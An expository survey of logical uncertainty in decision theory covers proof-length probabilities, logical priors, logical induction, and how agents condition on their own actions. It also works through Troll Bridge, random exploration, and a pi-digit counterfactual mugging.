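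The simplest way to use this would be to give each implication a probability that falls with the length of its proof. In a complicated environment, however, every relevant proof is long, and every payoff would end up with a probability close to zero. Slepnev and Christiano therefore compared the proofs for one action with each other. If an implication with a proof of length L gets the weight 2^(−L), and the proofs for the competing payoffs have lengths L1, L2 and so on, the first payoff gets the probability

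2^(−L1) / (2^(−L1) + 2^(−L2) + …).

Suppose there are only two proofs about what an action yields, a 10-bit proof that it yields 10 and a 12-bit proof that it yields 0. Their weights are 1/1,024 and 1/4,096, so the probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2. Adding a thousand bits to each proof would not change these probabilities.

The formula looks like Bayes' theorem, and the notes describe a random process in which it is Bayes' theorem. The process generates random proofs, with shorter ones more likely, and discards the invalid ones. Each remaining proof of "X implies Y" counts as an arrow from X to Y. The probability that the environment returns u if the agent returns a is the share of arrows ending at "the environment returns u" among all arrows from "the agent returns a" to any payoff. If an implication has several proofs, their weights add up.

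For each action with a provable payoff, these probabilities sum to 1. A sound formal system proves only one payoff for the action the agent actually takes, so that payoff gets probability 1. The agent can estimate these probabilities to any precision by sampling finitely many proofs. The notes compare this process to how people grow less confident in a conjecture as the obvious lines of proof fail.

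In the five-and-ten problem, a spurious proof only 20 bits longer than the ordinary one would get about a millionth as much weight. But the ordinary proof isn't guaranteed to be shorter, and an agent that trusts short proofs could be badly misled in an environment like Slepnev's from 2012, which runs a long computation before the payout.

The method also doesn't fully solve the problem of missing proofs. If no proof leads from an action to a payoff, there are no arrows to count and the conditional probability is undefined. Slepnev's final version draws proofs from several theories, some of which may be inconsistent, so an action with no provable payoff in one theory may have one in another.

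### Limited beliefs and random theories

Fallenstein got the idea of logical worlds from a paper by the logician Haim Gaifman on reasoning with limited resources. Demski's *Logical Prior Probability* (2012) describes Gaifman's system as one that gives probabilities only to a finite set of sentences. Beliefs about these sentences have to be consistent only along deductions in which every step belongs to the set. Gaifman's example is the seventeenth-century scholar Marin Mersenne, who believed that 2^67 − 1 is prime. A 1903 proof showed that it isn't. Together with Mersenne's other beliefs about multiplication, the mistake implies that 0 = 1. On Gaifman's account, Mersenne could still have reasonable probabilities as long as every deduction of the contradiction used a statement outside the set.

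Demski's proposal assigns a prior probability to every sentence of first-order logic, the standard logic of "and", "or", "not", "every" and "some". It builds a theory by drawing random sentences from a simple grammar that favours short ones. Whenever a sentence would contradict those already in the theory, the process discards it and draws another. The process never ends, and the prior probability of a sentence is the probability that the process eventually adds it to the theory.

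These probabilities obey the usual laws. A provable sentence can't contradict a consistent theory, so the process never discards it and eventually draws it, which gives it probability 1. A refutable sentence can never be added. If A implies B and A is already in the theory, any sentence that contradicts B also contradicts A, so B can't be excluded and is at least as probable as A. Slepnev's notes describe a similar process devised by Fallenstein and Christiano. It goes through the possible axioms one at a time and, if the theory so far doesn't settle an axiom, adds either the axiom or its negation at random.

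No computer can carry out Demski's process exactly, because no general test shows that a set of sentences is consistent, so Demski approximates it by repeated sampling. To estimate the probability of A, a program draws random sentences one at a time. After each draw, it searches for contradictions for a set time and removes the latest sentence if it finds any. When it draws A or not-A, it records which it drew and starts a new sample with slightly more time for each search. Every contradiction has a proof of finite length, so undetected contradictions become rarer as the search time grows, and the share of samples with A approaches the probability that the exact process assigns to A.

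The approximations are arguably more useful to an agent than the prior itself. If a theorem's proof takes too long to find, the program treats the theorem like any other undecided statement and assigns it a probability based on how well it fits the available evidence. A claim about all numbers would then tend to become more probable as the program confirms more instances, although Demski couldn't make this precise. But its probability needn't approach 1 as the number of confirmed instances grows without limit, which Demski considered a defect in some settings.

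*Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic* (2012), by Marcus Hutter and colleagues, proves that some priors meet a longer list of requirements. Garrabrant and colleagues count this kind of learning from instances among the properties that Hutter's group wanted. But Will Sawin and Demski showed in 2013 that no computable process can approximate such a prior.

### Why no computable probability respects every proof

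*At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel, 2026) determines how close probabilities for logical statements can come to being computable. It requires only that every theorem of Peano arithmetic gets probability 1 and that, when two statements are provably incompatible, the probability that either is true is the sum of their probabilities. No computable function meets both conditions.

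The proof that no program can compute these probabilities to any desired precision is by contradiction. If such a program existed, we could use it to build a theory by going through the sentences of arithmetic in order. For each one, we would keep either the sentence or its negation, whichever the program first shows to have a positive joint probability with everything kept so far. At least one of the two always does, so the search always ends. The result would be a computable theory that settles every arithmetical sentence without contradicting Peano arithmetic, which is impossible by Gödel's first incompleteness theorem.

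Some probabilities that meet the conditions are computable in the limit, which means a program can produce a series of guesses that converge on the right number. Mercier and colleagues construct examples but consider them useless in practice, because no one can tell at any stage how far the current guess is from the limit, or whether it is too high or too low. Demski's sampling has the same weakness.

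If the probability of a general claim must equal the limit of the probabilities that its first n instances all hold, the only probability function left for purely arithmetical sentences gives 1 to every truth and 0 to every falsehood. Alfred Tarski proved that no formula of arithmetic can define this function, so it isn't computable even in the limit.

Mercier and colleagues suggest assigning probabilities to "impossible worlds", sets of sentences that need not be consistent. Instead of having to know every theorem, an agent would only have to be certain of B once it had learned both A and "A implies B". Fallenstein's logical worlds are impossible worlds in this sense, and they meet this requirement if the list of theorems is long enough to rule out every world that marks A and "A implies B" as true and B as false.

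### Logical induction

Garrabrant and colleagues let the probabilities violate the laws of probability at any given time but require them to improve. They imagine a market in mathematical statements. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, and its price on day n is the reasoner's probability for the statement that day. A slow deductive process outputs theorems as the market runs. By day n, for example, it might have output every theorem of Peano arithmetic with a proof of at most n characters.

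Traders buy and sell at the current prices. The time a trader has to work out its strategy for day n may grow only polynomially with n, that is, no faster than some fixed power of n. Garrabrant and colleagues value a trader's holdings under every way of marking sentences true or false that fits the theorems published so far and the rules for "and", "or" and "not". A trader exploits the market if these values, over all the days, have a lower limit but no upper limit. A logical inductor is a market that no such trader exploits.

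Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share a day. If the theorem appears on day 100, the trader has risked at most $50 by then, and from that day on it makes 50 cents a day without risk, so it exploits the market. Traders can also profit from statements that nobody will ever prove. Suppose Peano arithmetic proves "P or Q" but neither P nor Q. Ten shares of P at 20 cents and ten of Q at 30 cents cost $5, and once "P or Q" appears, they are worth at least $10 together.

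The main theorem is that an algorithm can compute such prices for any deductive process. In a comment on Yuan's post, Oscar Cunningham explains how the algorithm works. It simulates all the permitted traders and combines them, with different weights, into one large trader that can exploit any market that any of them can exploit. Each day it looks for prices at which the combined trader wouldn't buy or sell anything. If the combined trader never trades, it can't exploit the market, and neither can any of its members.

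Such prices might not exist if traders could react abruptly. For example, if a statement is true exactly when its own price is below 50 cents, a trader who bought it below 50 cents and sold it at 50 cents or more would want to trade at every price. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore require each trader's orders to change continuously with the prices, so a trader who switches from buying to selling must do neither at some price in between. A fixed-point theorem then shows that suitable prices exist for all the statements at once.

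The guarantees hold because a trader could profit if they failed. If the price of a statement kept swinging between two levels, a trader could buy low and sell high forever, so every price converges. If the price of a statement that Peano arithmetic can't refute fell towards zero, a trader with $1 could buy one share for 50 cents, another for 25 cents, another for 12.5 cents and so on. The trader would collect an unlimited number of shares that might each be worth $1, so such a statement keeps a positive probability in the limit. The limiting prices also obey the ordinary laws of probability.

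More usefully for an agent, a logical inductor can assign good probabilities to statements before they are proved. Suppose a very slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but Peano arithmetic can prove this only one input at a time, by running the program. The inductor eventually becomes confident on day n that the program's output on input n is 0, 1 or 2, however long that would take to check. It also learns to make the probabilities of the three outputs add up to about 1. If a particular output from another program implies that this one returns 0, the inductor learns to make "this one returns 0" at least about as probable as that output. When no permitted method can predict a sequence, the inductor learns the frequencies, so it assigns a probability of about 10 percent to a distant digit of pi being 7, if those digits are that hard to predict.

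Two programs can be related more loosely than by strict implication. In a comment on Yuan's post, Benson-Tilsen considered two series of hard-to-decide statements in which matching statements are usually both true or both false. A logical inductor learns to give matching statements similar probabilities, except where it can predict the differences. If the two series described an agent's choices and a predictor's forecasts over a long run of problems, the inductor would learn the kind of loose connection that Dai's module was supposed to find. Mike Shulman replied that few of the analogies mathematicians use could be written as neatly matched lists.

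All these guarantees concern the long run. A logical inductor would remain one even if every price were set to zero on day 23, so the criterion doesn't ensure sensible probabilities on the day an agent has to act. It also doesn't determine a unique set of prices. Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm theoretically interesting but impractical. It uses its resources inefficiently, and an agent can't direct it toward the statements that matter for a decision. Like Demski's prior, it can't become certain of every general claim as it checks all the instances, because no computable method whose limiting probabilities obey the ordinary laws of probability can do so. Garrabrant and colleagues say it is unclear how well a logical inductor handles questions about what would follow from something false.

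*Plausibility and probability in deductive reasoning* (MacFie, 2017) also treats probabilities for unproved statements as betting odds. Its model of fair bets allows for traders with limited computing power. MacFie relates the model to the mathematician Doron Zeilberger's idea of "semi-rigorous" proofs and remarks that such proofs would be inherently subjective.

### How an action enters

The methods differ in what they give probabilities to and in how an agent could use them:

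| Method | What gets a probability | Computability | How an action enters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fallenstein's logical worlds | Every sentence up to a fixed length | Computable in principle, but far too slow to run | The agent conditions on the sentence that it follows a given policy |
| Slepnev and Christiano's proof lengths | Provable implications from an action to a payoff | Sampling gives any precision, if the action has a provable payoff | The action is the premise of the implication |
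| Gaifman's limited beliefs | A chosen finite set of sentences | Consistency matters only for deductions within the set | No special role |
| Demski's random theories | Every sentence of first-order logic | Only in the limit, with no known margin of error | No special role |
| Logical induction | Every sentence of a formal language, with new prices each day | Computable each day, with guarantees only in the long run | No special role |

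Only the methods of Fallenstein and of Slepnev and Christiano include a rule for choosing an action. An agent that used Demski's prior or a logical inductor would need to add one, and the simplest way would be to condition on the sentence "the agent program returns a" for each action a. That sentence is false for every action except the one the agent takes, and a long enough proof would refute it.

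## What it means to condition on one's own action

An agent conditions on an action a by reasoning as if it had just learned that "the agent program returns a" is true, and working out how probable each payoff is given that. Evidential decision theory ranks actions in this way. An agent with accurate probabilities for logical statements can still choose badly by this method, because its probabilities can be accurate about everything that happens but badly wrong about the actions it doesn't take.

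### Accurate probabilities that mislead

The simplest case is the malicious module described earlier, from a comment on *What a reduction of “could” could look like*. world() returns 1,000 if agent() returns 1 and 5 otherwise. The module assigns 99 percent confidence to "if agent() returns 1, world() returns 1", so the agent returns 2, which makes the implication vacuously true. One reader concluded that a mathematical intuition module could be both perfectly truthful and evil. Another, to whom Dai had explained the idea, thought that proving that the module worked would require too many assumptions about its good behaviour, which human mathematical intuition doesn't satisfy.

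Part of the trouble comes from using the probability of an implication. An implication is false only when its premise is true and its conclusion false, so

P(if a, then u) = 1 − P(a and not u).

Suppose the agent gives itself a 1 percent chance of returning 1. The probability that it returns 1 and doesn't get a given payoff can't exceed 0.01, so every implication from that action to a payoff has a probability of at least 0.99. These implications don't exclude each other, even though the payoffs do, because they are all true if the agent doesn't return 1. The commenter was therefore wrong to assume that their probabilities could be added up.

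The conditional probability, P(u given a) = P(a and u) / P(a), leaves out the cases where the agent does something else. Take a module that understands world() and gives 1 percent to "agent() returns 1 and world() returns 1,000" and 99 percent to "agent() returns 2 and world() returns 5":

| Payoff | Probability of "if agent() returns 1, world() returns this" | Probability of this payoff given that agent() returns 1 |
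|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.99 | 0 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 0.99 | 0 |

An agent that conditions on its own action expects 1,000 from the first action and 5 from the second, so it returns 1. The two columns must agree only when an implication is certain. If "if a, then u" has probability 1 and a has positive probability, then u given a also has probability 1.

Conditioning doesn't make every accurate module safe, though. Suppose a second module gives 99 percent to "agent() returns 2 and world() returns 5" and 1 percent to "agent() returns 1 and world() returns 1". An agent that conditions on these numbers expects 1 from returning 1 and 5 from returning 2, so it returns 2 and gets 5. The module gave 99 percent to what happened. The module in the table would do much worse on the same test, because its good advice leads the agent to take an action to which it gave only 1 percent.

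In this small environment, a short proof shows the second module's mistake. When the relevant proof is too long to find, comparing the module's probabilities with what happens won't reveal the mistake.

### Improbable actions

If the agent is certain that it won't take an action, the formula for conditional probability divides zero by zero. Soares and Fallenstein see this as an obstacle to any updateless agent that maximizes expected utility. If a deterministic program returned something other than what it returns, which laws of logic would it break, and what would happen to other programs? They aren't sure that such questions have meaningful answers.

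Conditional probabilities are also unreliable when the action is very unlikely. If an action has a probability of one in a million, moving a millionth of the total probability from one payoff to another can change the conditional probability of a payoff from 0 to 1. Experience may never correct the error. In a market like that of Garrabrant and colleagues, a bet on a payoff conditional on an action amounts to a contract that returns the stake if the agent does something else, so traders can't profit by correcting a wrong price for an action the agent never takes.

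Even a complete and accurate table of probabilities leaves open some questions about untaken actions. Suppose you guess that a fair coin will land heads, and it lands tails. How would it have landed if you had guessed tails? The obvious answer is tails, because we hold the result fixed and change the guess. But if we instead hold fixed the fact that the guess and the result differ, the coin would have landed heads.

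The second answer is silly, but the probabilities don't rule it out. If you are equally likely to guess heads or tails, all four combinations of guess and result have a probability of 1/4. The result is independent of the guess, and so is whether they match. We reject the second answer because of our causal knowledge that guesses don't affect how coins land. A "thin" concept of a counterfactual, a claim about what would have happened, permits either choice of what to hold fixed. A "thick" concept also specifies the right choice, as Judea Pearl's causal models do.

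Suppose you guess the result of a coin flip and ask what would happen if you guessed differently. You could hold fixed either the result or whether your guess matches it. Before you see the coin, both choices give tails a probability of one half whatever you guess, and they disagree only once you know the result. An agent that has proved facts about its environment must similarly decide which of them to keep when it imagines acting differently, and it has no equivalent of physics for theorems to help it decide. One suggestion is to hold the simpler statement fixed, but which statement is simpler depends on the language. If a language had a basic word for "the guess and the result match" and defined the result in terms of that word and the guess, the match would be the simpler statement.

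### Exploring at random

An agent can make sure it has experience of every action by sometimes acting at random. Demski's *Troll Bridge* presents this as a relative of the chicken rule. A stronger version of that rule requires the agent to take any action whose probability falls below some small number ε. An agent that explores at random instead takes each action with a small probability, whatever it believes.

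Random exploration can mislead an agent when the environment program runs the agent program more than once. Suppose an agent in Newcomb's problem normally takes both boxes but takes only box B on a random 1 percent of its runs. If the predictor's run and the agent's own run draw their random numbers separately, box B is full 1 percent of the time whatever the agent does. Taking one box then earns $10,000 on average, and taking both earns $11,000. An agent that normally takes one box and explores in the same way finds that taking one earns $990,000 on average and taking both earns $991,000, so it learns to take both. The agent sees the real payoffs, $1,000,000 for one box and $1,000 for both, only if both runs use the same random numbers. The random choices therefore have to be correlated across copies, and the agent usually can't arrange that because it doesn't control how a predictor runs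 its code.

The general difficulty, according to *Predictable Exploration*, is that random exploration shows an agent what happens when it takes an action unpredictably, while in Newcomb's problem and many games the payoff depends on what others predict. A commenter described exploration as cutting every logical link between the agent and whatever might predict it. That helps in games where an agent wants to be unpredictable, but it also cuts the links that let two players cooperate.

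Exploring on a schedule that others can foresee would preserve those links. But if the agent can also foresee the schedule, it knows what it will do, and the other actions are again too improbable to condition on. Predictably cooperating in the Prisoner's Dilemma also invites the other player to defect. *Predictable Exploration* therefore considers trying out whole policies, such as NicerBot, which cooperates with a probability slightly higher than its estimate of the other player's. This gives the other player a reason to cooperate. A shrewd opponent could still defect against NicerBot and hold out for a more generous policy.

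Another objection is that an agent required to try every action will eventually press a button that destroys the world, if it has one. In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021), Demski prefers an agent that experiments only when it expects the information to be worth the risk. Such an agent has a weaker guarantee of learning, because if it wrongly believes an action is catastrophic, it may never discover its mistake.

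### Changing a node in a graph

Functional decision theory instead represents the environment as a graph in which arrows run from each thing to whatever depends on it, with the agent's algorithm as its own node. To evaluate an action, the agent sets that node to the action, works out what changes further along the arrows, and holds everything else fixed.

In a graph of a Prisoner's Dilemma between copies, arrows run from the algorithm to both players' actions. Setting the algorithm's node to "cooperate" makes both players cooperate and yields 2, while setting it to "defect" makes both defect and yields 1. Causal decision theory changes only the agent's own physical action. If the other player cooperates with probability p, it calculates an expected payoff of 2p for cooperating and 2p + 1 for defecting, so it defects whatever p is.

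Soares and Fallenstein find two obstacles to making this precise. The first is drawing the graph, which requires recognizing that two physical processes implement the same algorithm, even if one is in an unfamiliar programming language or deliberately obscured. The graph must also account for imperfect copies. Suppose the opponent does what the agent does 80 percent of the time and the opposite otherwise. Cooperating is then worth 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 and defecting 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4, but the agent can calculate this only if the graph makes the opponent's action depend on both the agent's algorithm and a source of randomness.

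The second obstacle is working out what else changes when the node changes. This is easy for an opponent that copies the agent's output, but much harder for an algorithm that never refers to the agent but tends to agree with it, or for one that relies on a rough model of the agent. The agent was supposed to learn from the graph which logical facts depend on its action, but here whoever draws the arrows must already know this.

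According to the revision history of LessWrong's entry on updateless decision theory, Soares recalled that Dai doesn't endorse this focus on causal-style graphs and was holding out for an account that conditions on the action under a logically uncertain probability distribution. Conditioning doesn't need causal arrows, because the distribution already contains whatever connections the agent has found. But it has no separate rule for ignoring connections that shouldn't affect a choice, such as the correlation between smoking and cancer when a lesion causes both.

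### Substituting another program

One can also avoid impossible suppositions by writing the environment as a function that takes an agent program as input. The agent runs this function on each candidate program and picks the one with the highest payoff. It never has to suppose that a program returns something other than its actual output. In Newcomb's problem, the agent picks a program that always takes one box.

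On this view, causal decision theory gives the right answer for a different environment, where something can override the program's output after the predictor has run the program. Suppose a cosmic ray flips a bit in a reliable one-boxer's hardware and makes it take both boxes. If the predictor couldn't foresee the ray, the agent gets $1,001,000. The disagreement is then over whether a decision overrides the program's output, as the cosmic ray does, or is the output of the program that the predictor ran.

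Substitution has the drawback that Nesov had already identified: it misses a predictor that runs the differently written agent2().

Replacing the agent's code with a constant program also changes more than the output. PrudentBot, for example, reads its opponent's code and defects against a program that always cooperates. An agent that tries only constant programs against PrudentBot gets 0 for "always cooperate" and 1 for "always defect", so it defects. FairBot would get 2. The agent can discover this by adding FairBot to the candidates, but that shows FairBot's payoff, not its own. PrudentBot responds to the agent's actual code, so the agent still has to work out what PrudentBot can prove about that code.

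The method suits a programmer who is choosing which program to submit. An agent that is already running still faces the original question of what its own output implies. There may also be infinitely many candidate programs, and an environment in which programs simulate each other may never finish running.

### The troll under the bridge

*Troll Bridge* gives the strongest case against simple conditioning. Demski credits its results to Sam Eisenstat. An agent can cross a bridge, which is worth 10, or wade through the stream, which is worth 0. A troll will blow up the bridge, for a payoff of −10, if the agent crosses "for a dumb reason", such as unsound logic. In the first version, the troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses and Peano arithmetic is inconsistent.

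The agent looks for the best payoff that Peano arithmetic proves for each action and takes the action with the higher one. It crosses only if it finds a proof that crossing pays 10 or at least does no worse than the stream. Let B be the statement "if the agent crosses, it gets −10". Peano arithmetic can reason as follows:

1. Suppose B has a proof, and suppose the agent crosses.
2. Given its code, the agent must have found a proof that crossing pays 10 or 0.
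3. Crossing then has two different provable payoffs, so Peano arithmetic proves that the agent doesn't cross.
4. From this it can prove anything about crossing, including that crossing pays 10. It can also verify that the agent finds such a proof and crosses. So it proves both that the agent crosses and that it doesn't.
5. Peano arithmetic is therefore inconsistent, the troll blows up the bridge, and the agent gets −10.
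6. So if B has a proof, B is true.

By Löb's theorem, B has a proof. The agent finds it, compares the −10 for crossing with the 0 it can prove for the stream, and stays off the bridge. A commenter objected that the original presentation applied Löb's theorem while supposing that the agent crosses, which isn't valid in general. The steps above avoid this by making that supposition part of B and applying the theorem only after step 6.

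The same commenter had first pointed out that the argument fails if the agent crosses by default when its proofs don't favour either action. Demski answered that the troll can also blow up the bridge whenever the agent crosses by default. The agent then no longer reasons as if it could make arithmetic inconsistent, but it still concludes that crossing must end in an explosion.

### The same proof with probabilities

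We might expect an agent that weighs risks to cross the bridge, since Peano arithmetic is almost certainly consistent. Suppose the agent gives probability 1 to everything provable and 0 to everything refutable. If it gives crossing probability 0, it crosses at once, which is called the chicken rule. If it gives staying off probability 0, it stays off. Otherwise it conditions on each action and takes the one with the higher expected payoff, staying off if they are equal. The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of the chicken rule.

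Suppose again that B has a proof and that the agent crosses. B then has probability 1. If crossing had any positive probability, its conditional expected payoff would be −10 and the agent would have chosen the stream. The agent must therefore have crossed because of the chicken rule, so the troll blows up the bridge. So if B has a proof, B is true, and by Löb's theorem B has a proof. The agent becomes certain that crossing gives a payoff of −10.

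The size of the loss from the explosion doesn't affect the agent's decision. Suppose the explosion lowers utility by only 0.000001. In an ordinary expected-utility calculation, a probability of about one in ten million that the agent would cross for a good reason would be enough to justify crossing. The agent still doesn't cross, because the proof reduces that probability to zero.

This happens as long as the agent believes the proofs it finds and eventually finds this one, even if it doesn't know every theorem. A commenter objected that Löb's theorem concerns everything provable in Peano arithmetic, while a limited agent acts only on what it has found so far. Demski replied that Critch's version of the theorem, for proof searches with a length limit, should supply the missing steps under some extra assumptions.

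In the logical induction version, the agent meets the troll every day, takes its conditional expectations from a logical inductor, and sometimes explores at random. The troll now also blows up the bridge if the agent crosses while exploring. *Troll Bridge* states the result for this agent without proof, but the proof should go roughly as follows. Let B(n) be the statement that crossing on day n yields −10.

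1. Suppose B(n) has a proof short enough to appear before day n.
2. Traders then push the price of B(n) close to $1, and the expected payoff given crossing falls towards −10.
3. The agent crosses only if it happens to be exploring, and the troll blows up the bridge.
4. So if B(n) has such a proof, B(n) is true.

A length-limited form of Löb's theorem would then yield the proof for every sufficiently late day. Before then, the agent may cross safely for a long time, collecting 10 each day and apparently learning that the bridge is safe. Once it finds the proof, it crosses only when exploring, and the resulting explosions confirm what it has proved.

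Step 2 requires the price of B(n) to be much closer to 1 than the probability of crossing is to 0. Otherwise, the conditional expectation can stay high. If the market limits how much each trader can bet, the traders who trust the proof may be unable to move the price far enough. The agent would then disbelieve the proof if it saw one, so the argument for the proof's existence fails and the agent crosses. In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, Demski finds this way of avoiding the problem worryingly unprincipled. Making the agent respect logic more strictly improves its beliefs by every other standard, but here it would worsen the agent's decisions.

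### Is it a mistake not to cross?

For the agent that relies on proofs, staying off the bridge is defensible. Whether crossing is safe depends on the consistency of Peano arithmetic, which the agent can't prove, and it has no way to weigh an unproved possibility. Its belief about crossing is harder to defend, because it should be unsure what would happen but is certain there would be an explosion, as though crossing could make arithmetic inconsistent.

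One commenter thought it sounded sane for the agent to reason that if it crosses, it must have proved that crossing is good, and therefore proved its own consistency, which would make it inconsistent. Another commenter replied that this is the right inference for a bystander, who should expect an explosion if they know the agent's code and see it step onto the bridge. The agent is still deciding whether to step, so it shouldn't treat the step as evidence that its reasoning has already failed.

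Demski compares this to a chess player who sees a queen sacrifice that forces checkmate in four moves. The player reasons that only bad players endanger their queens, that a bad player would bungle the checkmate, and that the sacrifice would therefore fail. In later discussion, Demski conceded that a move that already looks bad may be fair evidence of more bad moves to come. The reasoning is circular when the move looks bad only because of the mistakes that would supposedly follow it.

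The probabilistic agent seems to be making a mistake. It had no independent reason to think crossing was dangerous, and it could have taken a calculated risk. A program that crosses without consulting any probabilities gets 10 when facing the same troll. The troll responds to the agent's reasons as well as its action, which one could call unfair, but it would leave the bridge standing if the agent crossed because crossing had the higher expected payoff.

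The probabilistic agent refuses to cross regardless of its initial beliefs, but an agent that learns from rewards without proving anything may cross. If it starts out believing that crossing is good, it crosses, gets 10, and keeps crossing. A troll that punishes exploration can stop such an agent only if the agent starts out pessimistic.

The chicken rule can't simply be dropped, because it blocks the spurious proofs that arise in much more ordinary problems. Weighting implications by the length of their proofs, as Slepnev and Christiano had proposed, doesn't help either. Eisenstat's problem was originally a counterexample to such proposals.

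### Keeping two sets of expectations

Demski's later answer, in *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, keeps conditional expectations but stops computing counterfactual ones from them. Demski argues that an agent is open to a Dutch book if its expectations for "if I did a" differ from its expectations given a, so the two should agree in every situation the agent actually meets, though they may differ in situations it only supposes.

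At the bridge, suppose both sets of expectations start at 10 for crossing and 0 for the stream, and the agent chooses by the counterfactual set. If B had a proof, the conditional expectation for crossing would drop to −10, but the counterfactual one could stay at 10. The agent could then cross for a good reason, and the troll would leave the bridge standing. A proof of B therefore no longer makes B true, so Löb's theorem can't be used to prove B. No proof of B is found, the conditional expectation stays at 10, and the two sets never disagree.

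A troll could punish any difference between the two sets, even one that is only supposed. Demski replies that such a troll would punish every agent that doesn't decide by conditioning. Agents that do decide by conditioning don't cross either, so no agent could get across, and refusing to cross would no longer look foolish.

This freedom makes counterfactual expectations hard to learn. Demski gives the example of a version of Newcomb's problem with $1 in the small box and up to $10 in the big one. Under a causal hypothesis, taking both boxes always earns $1 more than taking one. Under a rival hypothesis, taking one box earns $10 and taking both earns $1. Suppose the agent takes one box and gets $10. Under the causal hypothesis, taking both would have earned $11. The agent never sees the result of the choice it didn't make, so traders who bet that both boxes would have earned $1 can't collect,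 and the mistaken belief may last forever.

Bets that return the stake if the agent takes a different action would protect those traders. But the agent will cross the bridge only if the price of such a bet doesn't move automatically when someone proves "if the agent crosses, it gets −10". That means giving up the usual formula for conditional probability even where it doesn't divide by zero, which Demski calls a radical step. Demski hadn't constructed such bets for a logical inductor, and expected that an agent using them would probably still need the chicken rule.

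## Whether the agent should also ignore what it has proved

In all the procedures so far, an updateless agent keeps its original weights whatever it observes, but it acts on whatever it proves. Slepnev asked in *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* (2012) whether the agent should treat observations and proofs so differently. The question came from a version of counterfactual mugging that replaces the coin with a digit of pi. This version simplifies a bargaining problem of Dai's.

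### A coin made of arithmetic

Omega computes the millionth digit of pi and uses its parity as a logical coin. If the digit is even, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it is odd, Omega pays the agent $10,000, but only if the agent would have paid if the digit had been even.

Suppose an AI that can't compute the digit has to write a program, P, that will receive this offer. P will have enough computing power to check the digit, and the AI will get whatever P wins or loses. The only thing about P that matters is whether it pays when asked, so writing a P that pays amounts to accepting a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even. If the AI considers odd and even equally likely, it values the bet at $4,950 and writes a P that pays.

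By the time P has to pay, however, it can prove that the digit is even, so an odd digit looks as impossible to it as 2 + 2 = 5. An agent that finds the digit obvious should therefore apparently refuse to pay, even though an agent too weak to compute the digit should pay, and would build a strong agent that pays too.

Slepnev tentatively concluded that the agent needs a logical prior, which its programmer would fix in advance just like the weights on environment programs. The agent would then go on caring about worlds with an odd digit even after proving that there are none, which Slepnev found startling. Demski explains in *Naturalistic Logical Updates* (2016) that the original theory doesn't imply this, because its agent supposes false things only about its own output and never about pi. If it knows the digit is even, it leaves the odd worlds out of its calculation and refuses.

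One commenter on Slepnev's post thought that refusing was right. In Dai's procedure, the agent learns from an observation where it is within a fixed collection of possible worlds. When it proves something about pi, it learns what those worlds are like, which changes the value of every plan it might have made. The agent then has two valuations of the same plan, from before and after the proof, and the commenter saw no rule for choosing between them. Another contributor thought a logical prior was very likely the right answer for someone deciding what kind of AI to write. Dai was asking which decision theory one should follow oneself, which seemed much harder.

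### What Omega would have to compute

Another commenter objected that the problem isn't well defined. If the digit is odd, Omega has to work out what the agent would have done if the digit had been even and the agent had checked it. But an agent that checks correctly will find that the digit is odd. If the agent doesn't check, Omega can just tell it that the digit is even and see whether it pays. Someone conceded in reply that Omega now has to reason from an impossible supposition too, which made the problem about as hard to state as to solve.

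One possible solution is to split the agent's code into a function that computes the parity and another that takes a parity as input and decides whether to pay. Omega can then run the second function on "even" whatever the digit is. For agents whose code can't easily be split this way, someone suggested comparing proofs. Suppose that the digit is odd and that the agent's code tells it to pay when asked. "If the digit is even, the agent pays" and "if the digit is even, the agent doesn't pay" are then both vacuously true. But one can prove the first by reading the code, while the second requires a long proof that the digit is odd. Omega would use the shorter proof and treat the agent as one that pays.

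The outcome then depends on how hard the digit is to compute. If there were a very short proof that the digit is odd, the agent might be unable to make its willingness to pay easier to prove than that. One reader asked why the agent should lose $10,000 for this. The reply was that a logical coin has to be harder to settle than simple facts about the agent. If the coin were as easy to settle as 1 = 1, the AI that wrote P would also have known the result and would have had no reason to make P pay.

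Omega's reason for picking this digit may also matter. The result of an ordinary coin toss is independent of Omega's intentions, whereas Omega could have chosen a digit it already knew was even. A defender of the problem can stipulate an environment program in which Omega always uses the millionth digit, but a commenter replied that we would then want to know who wrote that program.

Scott Garrabrant gave Demski a different argument for paying, which *Naturalistic Logical Updates* reports from memory. Suppose Omega makes its prediction by simulating the agent and feeding it false arithmetic. An agent that has apparently proved that the digit is even can't tell whether it is the real agent or the simulated one. The real agent would rather keep its $100, and the simulated one would rather pay so that the real one gets $10,000. Since both run the same program, the agent should choose one policy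 for both and treat its own proof as another input. Demski wondered how much the argument depends on the details of Omega's computation. If Omega compares the lengths of proofs instead of running a simulation, it never deceives any copy of the agent, and the argument would need other support.

### Choosing the next program to run

*Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* describes the search for a procedure that pays in the mugging but still computes the digit when someone offers an ordinary bet on it. Slepnev and Christiano wanted a prior that covers theories with undiscovered contradictions, and their first two attempts failed.

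The first attempt was to build theories by adding one axiom at a time, checking only for short proofs of a contradiction. This can get stuck when an axiom and its negation each lead to a short contradiction. The next attempt was to give each complete theory a "quality", the probability that it passes a randomly chosen consistency check. A counterfactually implies B if the best theory containing both is as good as the best theory containing A. But Peano arithmetic then counterfactually implies both that it is consistent and that it isn't, because you can add either statement to it without a contradiction.

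Their third attempt applied the earlier distribution over random proofs, which favours short ones, to several theories at once. Slepnev called the result UDT1.5, because a whole new version number seemed too much for something that might turn out to be wrong. It works as follows:

1. The programmer fixes weights for a list of theories, which may be inconsistent. For example, Peano arithmetic plus "the digit is even" and Peano arithmetic plus "the digit is odd" might each get a weight of one half.
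2. The agent considers the programs, B, that it could run next.
3. For each B, it draws theories according to their weights and random proofs from those theories. It keeps the valid proofs of statements of the form "if the agent runs B, the environment program returns u". The share of these proofs that end in a particular u is the probability of u given B.
4. The agent runs the B with the highest expected payoff, gives it any observation as input, and returns whatever B returns.

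One of the two theories in step 1 is contradictory, so it proves every payoff for every program. But proofs that use the contradiction have to derive it first, which makes them long, so the agent rarely draws them.

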